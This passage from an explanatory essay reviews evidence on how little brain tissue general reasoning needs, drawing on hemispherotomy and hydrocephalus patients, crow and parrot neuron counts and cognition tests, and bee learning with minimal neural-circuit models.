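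Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, looked for the crowding effect in 22 people who had had a hemispherotomy. They counted a person as showing it if verbal IQ was at least ten points higher than performance IQ, which measures nonverbal skills. Typical verbal and performance IQs were 85.5 and 64.5 in the crowding group, compared with 71.5 and 73.5 in the others.

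The midpoint of the two scores is nearly the same in both groups, at 75 and 72.5. Competition between language and spatial skills for a fixed amount of tissue would produce this pattern, but sorting people by the gap between their two scores can easily produce it too. The scans are more persuasive. Among people who had lost the use of the left hemisphere, those with crowding showed signs of more orderly fibres in part of the right side's main language pathway. This suggests that language had changed the right hemisphere, but it doesn't prove that the change displaced other abilities.

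Crowding also can't explain every perceptual deficit. Four of Kliemann's six participants had kept the left hemisphere, where language normally develops, and three of those four had perceptual scores of 86 or less. They lacked the right hemisphere, which usually specialises in spatial tasks. *Growing Up Without a Right Hemisphere* (Smith and Young, 2026) describes a boy who lost his at six months. He was still impaired on spatial tests at ages six and ten, despite a long period without seizures, so his left hemisphere apparently could not fully take over the missing skills even after years.

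### Learning with half a brain

These patients offer a rare chance to distinguish how much brain a person needs to learn from how much they need afterwards. The man with the highest verbal score in Kliemann's group, 118, began having seizures at ten and lost his right hemisphere at eleven. By then he had already learned to talk and reason with two hemispheres. His case shows that one hemisphere is enough to keep those abilities and build on them, but not that one would have been enough to learn them in the first place.

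The man who had surgery at three months did nearly all his learning with one hemisphere. He had the lowest scores in the group, although his malformed cortex may explain that better than the timing of his surgery does. The two people who had strokes around birth are probably the best evidence that one hemisphere can do the learning too. Their left hemispheres were damaged before they could learn any words, yet their verbal scores are 101 and 109.

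A few people lose a hemisphere even earlier, in a condition called hemihydranencephaly, where fluid replaces one hemisphere before birth. *Hemihydranencephaly* argues that these people show what a single hemisphere can do more clearly than surgical patients, because their two hemispheres never worked together after birth. It finds that severe intellectual disability is uncommon among the reported cases. *One Hemisphere Can Succeed in Normal Cognition and Daily Functioning* (Liu, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a similar case, a 29-year-old woman with normal cognition and a steady job. Large parts of her left hemisphere had failed to develop after a head injury at two months. Doctors are more likely to publish surprising cases than disappointing ones, so we shouldn't take these reports as typical.

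Granovetter and colleagues found that age at surgery didn't predict how parents rated their children's thinking, even though young brains adapt more easily. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues' *Case Report* (2022) describes a high-functioning man who had the operation as an adult, after a massive stroke.

One reason may be that the children who have surgery earliest are often the sickest. In Pulsifer and colleagues' study, those with malformed cortex had surgery at an average age of 4.6, compared with 9.2 for those with Rasmussen's encephalitis. Waiting also does harm if the seizures continue. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* cites a study of 25 children under three in which a longer delay between the first seizure and surgery predicted worse cognitive results. It is therefore hard to separate the benefit of a young brain from the effects of severe disease and delayed surgery.

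### What one can subtract

The cortex contains most of the brain's synapses, so a person with one hemisphere should have about half the usual total. If the usual total is 100 trillion, the upper bound falls to about 50 trillion.

This would be wrong if the remaining hemisphere grew many extra connections. *Morphometrics of the Preserved Post-Surgical Hemisphere in Pediatric Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* compared 32 patients with large childhood resections to 51 other people and found no sign of compensating growth in volume. The right hemisphere had a larger surface but a thinner cortex and less cortical volume than usual after surgery on the left, while the left hemisphere showed no such differences after surgery on the right. The remaining hemisphere could still contain more synapses than is normal for its volume, but nobody has counted them in these patients.

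A factor of two is also smaller than the uncertainty in the original synapse count. And it can't be applied repeatedly. Some people do well with only the left hemisphere and others with only the right, but this doesn't mean that a person could do without half of whichever one remains. (People can live with either kidney, but not with neither.)

### Hydrocephalus

Claims that people can reason normally while missing much more of their brain usually rely on cases of hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the ventricles, the cavities deep inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue outwards against the skull. In 1980 the journal *Science* reported on the work of John Lorber, a British paediatrician who had scanned many people with hydrocephalus. One was a university student with a high IQ whose skull seemed to contain mostly fluid. In 2007 French doctors described a civil servant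 with enormously enlarged ventricles. Kliemann and colleagues cite this case as a notable example of thinking that survives a very abnormal anatomy.

Scans of such people show where the tissue is and how much room it takes up, but not how many neurons or synapses it contains. Slow pressure can squeeze and stretch tissue without destroying most of its cells. If these people did have a tenth of the usual synapses and reasoned normally, their cases would lower the bound far more than hemispherectomy does.

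A thin layer of brain tissue can also contain more than it appears to on a scan. Suppose the brain were a ball of 1,250 cubic centimetres, roughly the normal volume. If fluid filled all but the outer centimetre, the scan would look almost empty, but about 480 cubic centimetres of tissue would remain, nearly 40% of the original. If the layer were only a millimetre thick, about 55 cubic centimetres would remain, less than 5%. The size of the supposed loss therefore depends almost entirely on measuring the thickness accurately, and Lorber never fully published the data that would let others check his measurements.

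The fluid collects in the ventricles, which lie next to white matter. White matter contains few synapses, and the cortex is on the outside of the brain, so a person could lose a great deal of volume from the inside and keep most of their cortical synapses.

Lorber's student had a test score and a degree, so we also know more about his ability than about the civil servant's. Retellings of the civil servant's case usually rely on his job, but people with a wide range of reasoning ability hold jobs. Neither case includes a count of what was missing, so we can't subtract the loss from a normal brain's total. Both cases do show that a brain can work in a very unusual shape.

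### Ordinary differences in brain size

Healthy people's brains also differ in size. Studies that compare brain scans with intelligence tests find that people with larger brains score slightly higher on average, but the correlation is weak.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so even a correlation of 0.3 would mean that brain volume accounts for only 9% of the variation in test scores. Someone whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average, and so larger than those of 84% of people, would be expected to score 0.3 × 15, or 4.5, IQ points above average. That difference is too small to predict much about an individual, and part of it may come from things like childhood nutrition that affect both brain size and scores.

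Extending this line to very small brains would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that the relationship stays straight so far outside the normal range. The ability to reason could just as well decline slowly and then collapse. If the standard deviation of brain volume is 10% of the average, half a brain is five standard deviations below average, and a correlation of 0.3 predicts a loss of 22.5 points, for an IQ of about 78. This happens to match the average for the stroke patients in Pulsifer and colleagues' study, but those patients had also had years of seizures.

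Differences between the sexes are another reason not to treat brain volume as a measure of ability. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, but men and women have similar average scores on tests of general intelligence. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because test designers have often chosen questions on which the sexes do equally well. Still, the extra volume is unlikely to be essential to reasoning, since women reason normally without it.

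Volume is also a poor measure of the number of synapses, since it includes white matter, blood vessels and glia, and the density of neurons varies between regions. The people with the fewest cortical neurons have about half as many as the people with the most. If they reasoned normally, ordinary variation would justify lowering the estimated minimum for normal reasoning by about as much as hemispherectomy does.

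### People born without a cerebellum

A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum. They are usually clumsy and late to walk and talk, and many have some intellectual impairment. But some reach adulthood, hold conversations and manage much of their daily lives.

A person without a cerebellum has about 16 billion neurons instead of 86 billion, the largest reduction in any living person. The number of synapses hardly changes, because the cerebellum has only a few per cent of them. These cases therefore do little to lower the bound if one compares a model's parameters with synapses rather than neurons.

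The cases of people without a cerebellum also can't be combined with the hemispherectomy cases to show that a person can reason with half a cortex and no cerebellum. The first group has both hemispheres and the second has a cerebellum, so each may rely on the part the other lacks.

### The small brain of *Homo floresiensis*

*Homo floresiensis*, the "hobbit", had a brain about a third the size of ours. It was healthy and complete, unlike a patient's brain, and natural selection had shaped it to work at that size. If these people could reason as we do, the bound would fall by a factor of about three.

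The evidence for their abilities is stone tools and animal bones from the cave where they lived. Archaeologists first thought they hunted and used fire, but later dating of the deposits raised the possibility that modern humans had left some of the traces. Making simple stone tools takes skill and some planning, but it doesn't show that they had language or could solve many unfamiliar kinds of problem. A fossil skull preserves only the brain's volume, so the factor of three assumes that their brain tissue was as densely connected as ours.

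## How do crows and parrots rival apes with much smaller brains?

A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, yet ravens score about as well as chimpanzees on several tests of self-control and reasoning. This is partly because birds have far more neurons in each gram of brain. But a raven still has only about a sixth as many neurons as a chimpanzee in the part of the brain most important for reasoning. Either the chimpanzee's extra neurons add little to its reasoning, or the tests are too easy or too narrow to show what they add. Behavioural evidence so far can't establish which explanation is right.

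### Small neurons, tightly packed

The pallium is the part of the vertebrate forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. A bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters of cells rather than a layered sheet, and neuroscientists long mistook it for enlarged basal ganglia, which are structures deep in the mammalian brain. This mistake implied that birds lacked the brain structures needed for complex thought. When Irene Pepperberg began studying grey parrots in the late 1970s, a reviewer of her grant proposal asked what she had been smoking, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022).

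In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons of 28 bird species with the isotropic fractionator, the method also used to estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. The main result, as summarised in *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016), is that songbirds (the group that includes crows) and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

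*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reports 1.2 billion pallial neurons in the raven, 1.28 billion in the kea (a New Zealand parrot) and 7.4 billion in the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee's brain weighs about 27 times as much as the raven's but has only about six times as many pallial neurons. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, about 13 times as many as the raven's pallium.

Birds can pack neurons so tightly because the neurons are small and stay small in larger brains. In most non-primate mammals, the cortex grows in volume faster than it gains neurons. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, cite evidence that this doesn't happen in songbirds and parrots. Chappell suggests that the short distances between neurons may also speed up communication.

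Songbirds and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. For every 100 neurons in the cerebellum, mammals have about 26 in the pallium, songbirds 98 and parrots 160, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*.

A pigeon's neuron uses only about a third as much energy as a mammal's. If the same is true of crows and parrots, it would help explain how they can sustain so many neurons.

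These findings weaken the argument that natural selection has already reduced brains to the smallest workable size. Chappell attributes the birds' dense brains to the need to keep weight down for flight. If evolution could fit twice as many neurons into the same mass and run each one on a third of the energy, then primate brains are far from the lightest or most energy-efficient possible. They could still have no more neurons than they need, though.

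Comparing neuron counts may also overstate birds' computing capacity. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* points out that birds lack pyramidal neurons, whose long extensions link distant regions of the cortex, and argues that birds would need more neurons to do the same computation. If so, the chimpanzee's real advantage over the raven is more than sixfold, which makes the raven's comparable performance harder to explain.

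### Where the extra neurons are

The total number of neurons may matter less than where they are. Some parts of the pallium mainly receive signals from the senses or control movement. Associative areas lie between these and combine information from many sources, so they are a likely place for flexible thinking.

Ströckens and colleagues tested this idea with the ostrich, which has the largest brain of any bird but no reputation for intelligence. They compared four ostriches with four carrion crows, four hooded crows, four rooks, four pigeons and four chickens. They cut one half of each brain into thin slices, separated the regions under a microscope and counted the neurons in each region with the isotropic fractionator. (Birds' red blood cells have nuclei, unlike ours, so the researchers had to recognise them by their elongated shape and leave them out.)

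The ostrich's pallium weighed more than three times as much as the crows' and rooks', but it had only about 200 million neurons on each side. All three members of the crow family had over 300 million, though only the rooks' lead was statistically clear. The difference was larger in the two main associative areas, where the crows and rooks had twice as many neurons as the ostriches. Pigeons and chickens had fewer than 100 million neurons on each side of the pallium. They pack their neurons several times more tightly than ostriches do, so tight packing alone can't make a bird clever.

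Comparing ostriches with crows is a good test of whether brain weight matters, but only if ostriches are less intelligent than crows. The evidence for that is mostly that nobody has reported remarkable intelligence in ostriches.

Güntürkün and colleagues calculate from the same counts that crows have roughly as many associative neurons in total as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex alone, a region important for planning. They admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because chimpanzees have associative neurons in other regions too. It therefore doesn't show that crows have as many associative neurons overall.

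They also list four features that clever birds share with clever mammals:

- a large number of associative neurons in the pallium;
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply to the associative areas of dopamine, a chemical that helps regulate learning and motivation;
- groups of neurons whose activity can flexibly hold information in working memory, the short-term store used in thinking.

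The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, and Güntürkün and colleagues argue that the two groups evolved these features separately. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, a comparison of 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, similarly finds that neuron numbers increased independently in birds and mammals. If the same solution evolved twice, it may be hard to replace.

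But a feature that two clever groups share isn't necessarily what makes them clever. Güntürkün and colleagues raise this problem about the brain's large-scale wiring, which is very similar in pigeons and mammals but also in many species that aren't especially capable. They call for comparisons between more and less capable species within the same class of animals. The ostrich study makes this comparison for associative neurons, but the other three features still need one. Even if such comparisons show that a feature matters in animals, engineers might find a substitute that evolution couldn't easily have reached. For example, a computer can store a short list of items without anything resembling a bird's working memory.

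### Eight ravens and an ape's intelligence test

Most experiments on bird intelligence test one skill at a time, but in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave the same birds a wide range of tasks. They adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which co-author Esther Herrmann had helped design to compare young children with chimpanzees and orangutans. For example, the ravens pecked at their choices, whereas apes would have pointed.

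The two experimenters had raised the eight ravens by hand from the age of three weeks and tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, though one bird stopped cooperating during the second round. The tests covered six kinds of ability.

| Ability | Examples of tasks | Ravens compared with apes |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Find food under a cup after the cups have swapped places or the tray has turned | Lower |
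| Quantities | Choose the larger of two amounts, sometimes after the experimenter has added food out of sight | Similar |
| Causality | Find food from a rattle or a bump under a cloth; choose the string or cloth that will pull food closer | Slightly lower |
| Communication | Use a person's pointing to find food; show a person where food is | Slightly lower on some tasks, no clear difference on another |
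| Social learning | Copy a person's method of opening an apparatus | No clear difference |
| Theory of mind | Follow a person's gaze; work out which cup a person is trying to open | Similar |

The ravens performed this well at four months old, and their scores didn't change much over the next year. That is impressively early, but it may also mean that the battery measures basic skills that depend little on experience. For example, theory of mind normally means understanding what others know or intend, and Pika and colleagues acknowledge that following someone's gaze is at most a step towards it.

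The apparent pattern of strengths and weaknesses is also uncertain. The test of whether the differences between species varied from one ability to another gave a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Pika and colleagues describe it as significant. The study also tested only eight ravens, with just three trials per bird per round in social learning, so a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

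A more serious problem is that monkeys also do well on this battery. Pika and colleagues cite an earlier study in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons performed about as well as the great apes overall. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in tool use and spatial understanding, and the ravens did worst on spatial tasks. If monkeys nearly match apes on these tasks, a raven could score well and still be only as intelligent as a monkey.

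Low scores can mislead too. When another team gave a version of the battery to four species of parrot, the birds did no better than guessing on any of the six abilities. Parrots do well in other experiments, so the low scores probably reflect the test or how the team ran it. Pika and colleagues note that those parrots worked with many different people, none of whom had raised them.

### Self-control and short-term memory

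A study of self-control by Kabadayi and colleagues (2016), which Chappell reviews, directly compares ravens and chimpanzees. The experimenters put food in the middle of an opaque tube and let the animal learn to reach in through either end, then swapped the tube for a transparent one. An animal passed if it still went to an open end, and failed if it tried to grab the visible food through the wall.

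Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large. Among birds, species with larger brains tended to do better, but brain size couldn't explain why birds and primates performed similarly.

Chappell objects that this is a single task and that an animal's experience with transparent objects may affect its score. Four of the bird species improved during testing, though none of the three species in the crow family did.

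The parrot results make it doubtful that the tube task measures a general capacity for self-control. Parrots mostly do badly on it, yet Rössler and Auersperg describe a grey parrot named Griffin who could wait up to 15 minutes for a better reward. The experimenter left a cup in front of him with a few tokens, which he had learned stood for pieces of cashew, moved a cup with more tokens out of reach and told him to wait. In most trials he did. In another experiment, grey parrots waited up to 50 seconds for better food to rotate into reach. But when an experimenter added pieces of food one at a time and stopped as soon as the bird began to eat, grey parrots waited only two or three seconds. How much self-control grey parrots appear to have therefore depends heavily on the task.

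An experiment with 14 New Caledonian crows shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. An experimenter puts food under one cup several times, then visibly moves it to another, and the bird has to resist going back to the first cup. All 14 crows failed initially. The researchers then trained some of them to follow food in a human hand and others to control their impulses. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the birds trained to watch hands improved. The crows apparently failed because they had trouble following the experimenter's hand, which a monkey or ape may find easier.

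Working memory is easier to measure precisely. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a task that other researchers had used with monkeys. The crow saw two to five coloured squares on a screen. The squares disappeared briefly and returned with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square.

The two crows chose correctly 94% and 95% of the time with two squares, 82% each with three, 74% and 78% with four, and 56% and 57% with five, where guessing would have scored 20%. Balakhonov and Rose estimate the crows' capacity at about four items, similar to that of the monkeys and to the usual estimate for humans, although their calculations gave 3.1 and 3.4.

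This comparison is fairer than most because the monkeys had done nearly the same task. The choice of task matters a great deal, since other methods have put rhesus macaques' capacity at two items rather than four. Pigeons manage one or two. But the crows' scores dropped more sharply than the monkeys' beyond four squares, so their memories may work differently. People with larger working memories also tend to reason better, but a memory for four colours is only one component of reasoning.

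### Planning without foresight

Planning would be stronger evidence, because it seems to require imagining a situation that doesn't yet exist. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) offered ravens a choice that included a small immediate treat and an object that would be useful only later, either a tool for getting food or a token to exchange for it. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the ravens gave up the treat, chose the object and used it the next day to get a larger reward.

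In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind offers a simpler explanation. In associative learning, an animal gradually links objects and actions to the rewards that follow them. If a tool has often led to good food, the tool itself becomes valuable, and the animal may choose it over a small treat without planning ahead. Lind simulated this kind of learning and reproduced the main patterns in the ravens' choices and in those of apes in an earlier experiment.

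An experiment with four species of parrot suggests that tokens can acquire a value of their own. The birds chose between food and a token that they could exchange for food. They generally took the token when it would bring better food, and all but one took the food when it was better than anything the token would bring. But when the two were worth the same, about half of the grey parrots chose the token, even though exchanging it took effort and gained them nothing. Rössler and Auersperg also mention the possibility that the parrots enjoyed making the exchange or preferred to earn their food.

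Lind's simulation shows that associative learning could explain the ravens' behaviour, though it doesn't show that the ravens learned this way. The same explanation works for apes, so the simulation doesn't undermine the comparison between them. It does undermine the use of these experiments as evidence of foresight in either animal. If a simple learning rule can produce the behaviour, the behaviour is also very weak evidence of how large a brain has to be to plan.

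Researchers have recently looked for abstract abilities that are harder to explain by past rewards. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025) describes two carrion crows that learned to peck the odd one out among six shapes. Once they could do this with new shapes, they moved on to sets of four-sided figures, such as one asymmetric figure among five symmetric ones. No earlier set had contrasted one four-sided figure with another, so the birds couldn't have memorised which four-sided figure earned a reward. The study concludes that crows are sensitive to geometric regularity. That would be a surprising ability in a bird, but noticing that a shape is irregular is closer to perception than to solving an unfamiliar problem.

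### How general are these abilities?

Studies in this field often use small samples, such as two, eight or fourteen birds. Miller and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of how thinking develops in the crow family, and the median study had 12 subjects. The studies covered only 16 of the family's 139 species, and 45% of them included ravens.

Small samples are a serious weakness for judging what a typical raven can do or whether ravens and apes are equal on average. They matter much less for setting an upper bound on the minimum scale of general intelligence, because a single raven could set it. However, it is difficult to find one bird that has shown a wide enough range of abilities.

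Most of the famous results come from different species. New Caledonian crows plan sequences of tool use, the best working memory data come from carrion crows, and the planning experiments used ravens. Each species may also have skills that evolved for a particular purpose. Ravens, for example, hide food and steal from each other's stores, so an ability to think about future meals or other birds' intentions may not extend to new kinds of problems. Pika's ravens were tested on many tasks, but monkeys do nearly as well as apes on those tasks.

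Güntürkün and colleagues use two reviews to argue against the view that crows and parrots are specialists. One review covered eight areas of cognition and the other 28, and both concluded that crows, parrots and primates have broadly similar abilities. This makes it unlikely that the birds have just one or two isolated talents. But if many of the available experiments are too easy for apes or allow simpler explanations, reviews that combine them have the same weaknesses.

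Comparing crows with pigeons may better show what extra neurons do. Pigeons can learn abstract tasks, such as telling correctly spelled four-letter words from misspelled ones. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that pigeons and crows solve problems in similar ways, but that pigeons need more trials, need more examples to learn a general rule, and have more trouble applying the rule to something new. On this account, a larger pallium lets a bird learn more from less experience. The number of neurons an animal needs to master a task would then depend on how much practice it gets, just as the number of parameters a machine needs depends partly on how much data it has.

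### The missing synapse count

Nobody appears to have published a count of the synapses in the pallium of a crow or parrot. Researchers have measured synapse density in parts of other birds' brains. *Excitatory and inhibitory synapse reorganization immediately after critical sensory experience*, for example, reports measurements from zebra finches, but only from a small area that specialises in song. Those measurements are a poor basis for estimating the number of synapses in the whole pallium of a crow or parrot.

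The missing number of synapses per neuron matters because comparisons with artificial networks usually count connections rather than cells. Bird neurons are small, and a smaller cell has less surface on which to form synapses, so a raven's neuron may well have fewer than a chimpanzee's. The chimpanzee would have six times as many pallial synapses as the raven if their neurons had equal numbers, and 12 times as many if the raven's neurons had half as many. If bird neurons have more synapses than expected, the difference could almost disappear. For now, any estimate of a raven's total synapses multiplies a measured number of neurons by a guessed number of synapses per neuron.

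## What can a bee do with about a million neurons?

Honeybees can learn to choose whichever of two images matches one they have just seen, and bumblebees can learn to open a two-part puzzle box by following a bee that already knows how. Their brains are about a cubic millimetre in volume and have roughly a million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. If these tasks require abstract thought, a very small brain is capable of it. But researchers have built model circuits that reproduce bees' counting with four units and their matching with about five thousand, and neither circuit does much that could be called abstract.

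### The bee's brain

A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020, *Arthropod spatial cognition*). About 340,000 of them are in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that combine information from different senses and support learning. Most of these neurons are Kenyon cells, which receive signals from the areas that process sights and smells and pass them on to a much smaller group of output neurons. The output neurons influence what the bee does next, and rewards change the strength of their connections with the Kenyon cells.

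Other insects manage with far fewer neurons. Researchers at the University of Arizona adapted the isotropic fractionator to insects and estimated that a desert ant has only about 90,000 brain cells (Stolte, 2021, *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*). Pfeffer and Wolf mention a tiny wasp with just 215 brain neurons that still have nuclei, and insects about as small as this wasp can fly, mate and find hosts. Wulfila Gronenberg, who led the Arizona research, suggests that an insect may use one or a few neurons for a function that occupies thousands in a vertebrate, but perform it less precisely.

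### Sameness, difference and zero

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews a 2001 experiment that tested whether honeybees can learn a rule about how two things are related. Each bee flew past a sample image at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, each displaying an image. Only the arm whose image matched the sample held sugar solution. The sample changed between visits and the reward switched sides at random, so a bee couldn't succeed by always choosing the same image or the same side.

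Bees learned to choose the image that matched a sample they had just seen. One group trained on blue and yellow disks, and another on vertical and horizontal stripes. After 60 visits, the experimenters swapped the two groups' images, and both groups still tended to choose the match. A bee that had learned only to choose blue after seeing blue would not have known to match stripes. Bees also transferred the rule from smells to colours. Others learned the opposite rule, choosing the image that differed from the sample.

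The bees weren't especially good at the task. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) puts their average at around 75%, where guessing would score 50%. Bees need about three trials to associate a colour or smell with food, so 60 trials is a lot.

In a later experiment, bees matched images by the number of items in them, even when the items' colours, shapes and positions changed. They succeeded with two and three items, sometimes failed with four, and became less reliable with larger numbers.

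In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues showed honeybees images of one to six items and trained some to choose the image with fewer items and others to choose the one with more. They then showed the bees a blank image for the first time. Bees trained to choose the smaller number tended to prefer the blank, as if they had placed zero below one.

NPR's *Math bee* (2018) quotes the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder, who was surprised by the result but called the idea of an empty set a precursor to the number zero, which is a symbol. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) points out that the bees failed to choose the blank over two items. An animal that understood zero as the smallest number should have found that at least as easy as choosing zero over one.

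### Learning from other bees

Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility*, gave bumblebees a task that bees don't face in the wild. The bees first learned that a small ball at the centre of a platform meant a reward. The researchers then moved the ball away, and each bee had to bring it back. Some bees first watched a live or model bee do this, some watched the ball move, pulled by a hidden magnet, and some saw no demonstration.

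Bees that had watched another bee learned most efficiently. They also improved on the demonstration by usually moving the nearest ball, even when it was a different colour, whereas the demonstrator had always moved the furthest. This is probably the best evidence of flexibility in a bee, because the observers pursued the same goal with a different ball and route.

Part of the task may have been more familiar to the bees than it looks. Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* reports bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson's observation that bees naturally drag nesting material while walking backwards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017), the bees preferred to pull the ball backwards even after watching a model bee push it forwards. They may have learned where the ball should go and used a movement they already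 had.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) used a harder puzzle box. Pushing a red tab rotated a clear lid and gave access to sugar solution, but a blue tab blocked the red one, so a bee had to push the blue tab first, for no immediate reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. In the group's earlier study, 13 bees from two colonies had learned to open a one-step box without help.

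Training a demonstrator took about two days. Bees wouldn't touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward beneath it, and trained bees often still tried the red tab first. The researchers then paired demonstrators with 15 untrained observers. Five of the observers learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab.

All five had learned from demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. Another five observers had demonstrators that pushed the tabs separately, and none of them learned. This could be luck, since all five successes would fall among the ten observers with squeezing demonstrators about 8% of the time even if the technique made no difference. But Bridges and colleagues plausibly suggest that squeezing merges two steps into one and brings the first closer to the reward. Observers often followed the demonstrator so closely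 that they made the same movements. On this account, they learned one long rewarded action rather than a two-part plan.

### Counting with four units

Vasas and Chittka's network reproduces most of the bees' results on number without representing any numbers. It relies on the fact that bees inspect items one at a time, from a centimetre or two away, so that a pattern reaches the eye as a series of light and dark patches. The four units work as follows:

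1. The brightness unit responds whenever the light level changes, as it does when the bee crosses the edge of a dark shape.
2. The first memory unit receives a strong signal from the brightness unit and feeds its output back into itself. A single change drives it close to its maximum, so it shows that something has changed recently.
3. The second memory unit also feeds back into itself, but its input is weak. Each change raises it only slightly, so its level reflects the number of changes.
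4. The evaluation unit subtracts the second memory from the first. The more edges the bee has crossed, the lower the result.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first memory stays at 1 and each edge adds 0.03 to the second. The bee crosses two edges per item, so the evaluation is 1 − (4 × 0.03) = 0.88 for two items and 0.76 for four. For a task where bees had to choose two items rather than four, Vasas and Chittka set the threshold at about 0.8. The simulated bee leaves if the evaluation falls below the threshold and lands if it finishes the scan first. Reversing the rule makes it choose the larger number.

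The blank image gets the highest evaluation because it has no items to raise the second memory. The bee therefore doesn't need to have an idea of zero, or even to compare two images, since it can accept or reject each one separately. The network did better than real bees in that it also preferred zero to two.

Four is misleadingly low because it leaves out the neurons that detect the pattern, control the flight and keep track of which items the bee has already visited. Vasas and Chittka say that nobody fully understands how bees keep track of those items. They chose the connection strengths by hand and had to assume the flight paths in the zero experiment because Howard and colleagues hadn't recorded them. They also expect a real bee to need more neurons to cope with noise, perhaps tens for the memories alone. Even so, the circuit would take up a negligible part of the brain.

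### How flying simplifies the problem

An older model described in *Counting insects* used 530 units to estimate the number of items in a whole picture at once. Vasas and Chittka's model uses far fewer because the bee takes more time and examines the parts of the picture one at a time with the same detector. A convolutional network reuses its edge detector in a similar way.

A bee can also simplify a task by the way it flies. In one experiment, honeybees learned to tell whether a shape was above or below a reference figure. Vasas and Chittka cite high-speed video showing that the bees inspected only the bottom of the display. If they found the reference figure there, the other shape had to be above it, and if they found anything else, the other shape was below. This suggests that the bees only had to recognise one figure in one place, rather than understand a spatial relation.

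*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of scanning in a larger simulation of the bee's visual system. Twenty simulated bees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, the same cross turned by 45 degrees. They did best when they scanned only the lower half or lower left corner of the pattern, from 2 centimetres away and at a normal speed of 0.1 metres per second. They did worse when they hovered, flew three times as fast, scanned the whole pattern or viewed it from 10 centimetres away.

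### Sameness as a weaker signal

The matching experiment seems harder to explain as a simple trick because the bees applied the rule to new images. Cope and colleagues propose a mechanism for it based on a known property of Kenyon cells, whose response falls by up to half when a bee meets the same stimulus again. The total activity of these cells can therefore indicate whether a stimulus is new or repeated, whatever it looks or smells like.

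In their model, a few inhibitory neurons add up this activity. They have a high threshold, so only a new stimulus activates them. When active, they suppress the output neurons that would send the bee into an arm of the maze. Learning only has to adjust the strength of this suppression.

Suppose a bee sees blue at the entrance and must choose between blue and yellow. Blue produces a weak response and leaves the inhibitory neurons silent, while yellow activates them. If the bee enters the yellow arm anyway, the strength w of the inhibitory connection changes by

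Δw = −0.03 × (R − 2/3),

where R is 1 if the bee finds sugar and 0 if it doesn't. When the rule is to choose the match, yellow brings no sugar and w rises by 0.02, so the bee becomes less likely to choose new stimuli. When the rule is to choose the different image, yellow brings sugar and w falls by 0.01, which has the opposite effect. The same connection works for stripes because the inhibitory neurons respond to the amount of activity and not to its cause.

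The full model has 144 input neurons, 5,000 Kenyon cells, six inhibitory neurons and eight output neurons. Cope and colleagues simulated about as many bees as there had been real ones. The simulated bees learned at a similar rate to the real bees and transferred the rule to new stimuli, but they no longer transferred it when the researchers blocked learning in the inhibitory pathway.

The model has an easier task than a real bee because each stimulus activates its own separate group of input neurons, so the model doesn't have to do the difficult work of recognising an image. Its timing also doesn't closely match that of bees. Giurfa reports that bees remember the sample for about five seconds, but the weaker response in Kenyon cells lasts for minutes. If this weaker response were all bees needed, they should be able to wait longer between the sample and the choice.

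Giurfa welcomes the model but still concludes that bees use concepts, since they meet the standard that researchers apply to vertebrates. The disagreement is partly about whether to call a rule a concept if such a simple circuit can apply it. But two experiments are harder to explain by familiarity alone. In the number-matching task, the correct image didn't look like the sample. In the other experiment, bees saw three disks at once and learned to choose either the odd one out or one of the matching pair, then did the same with new colours. Giurfa suggests they may have used number there too, by distinguishing one disk from two.

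### Is flexible thought cheap?

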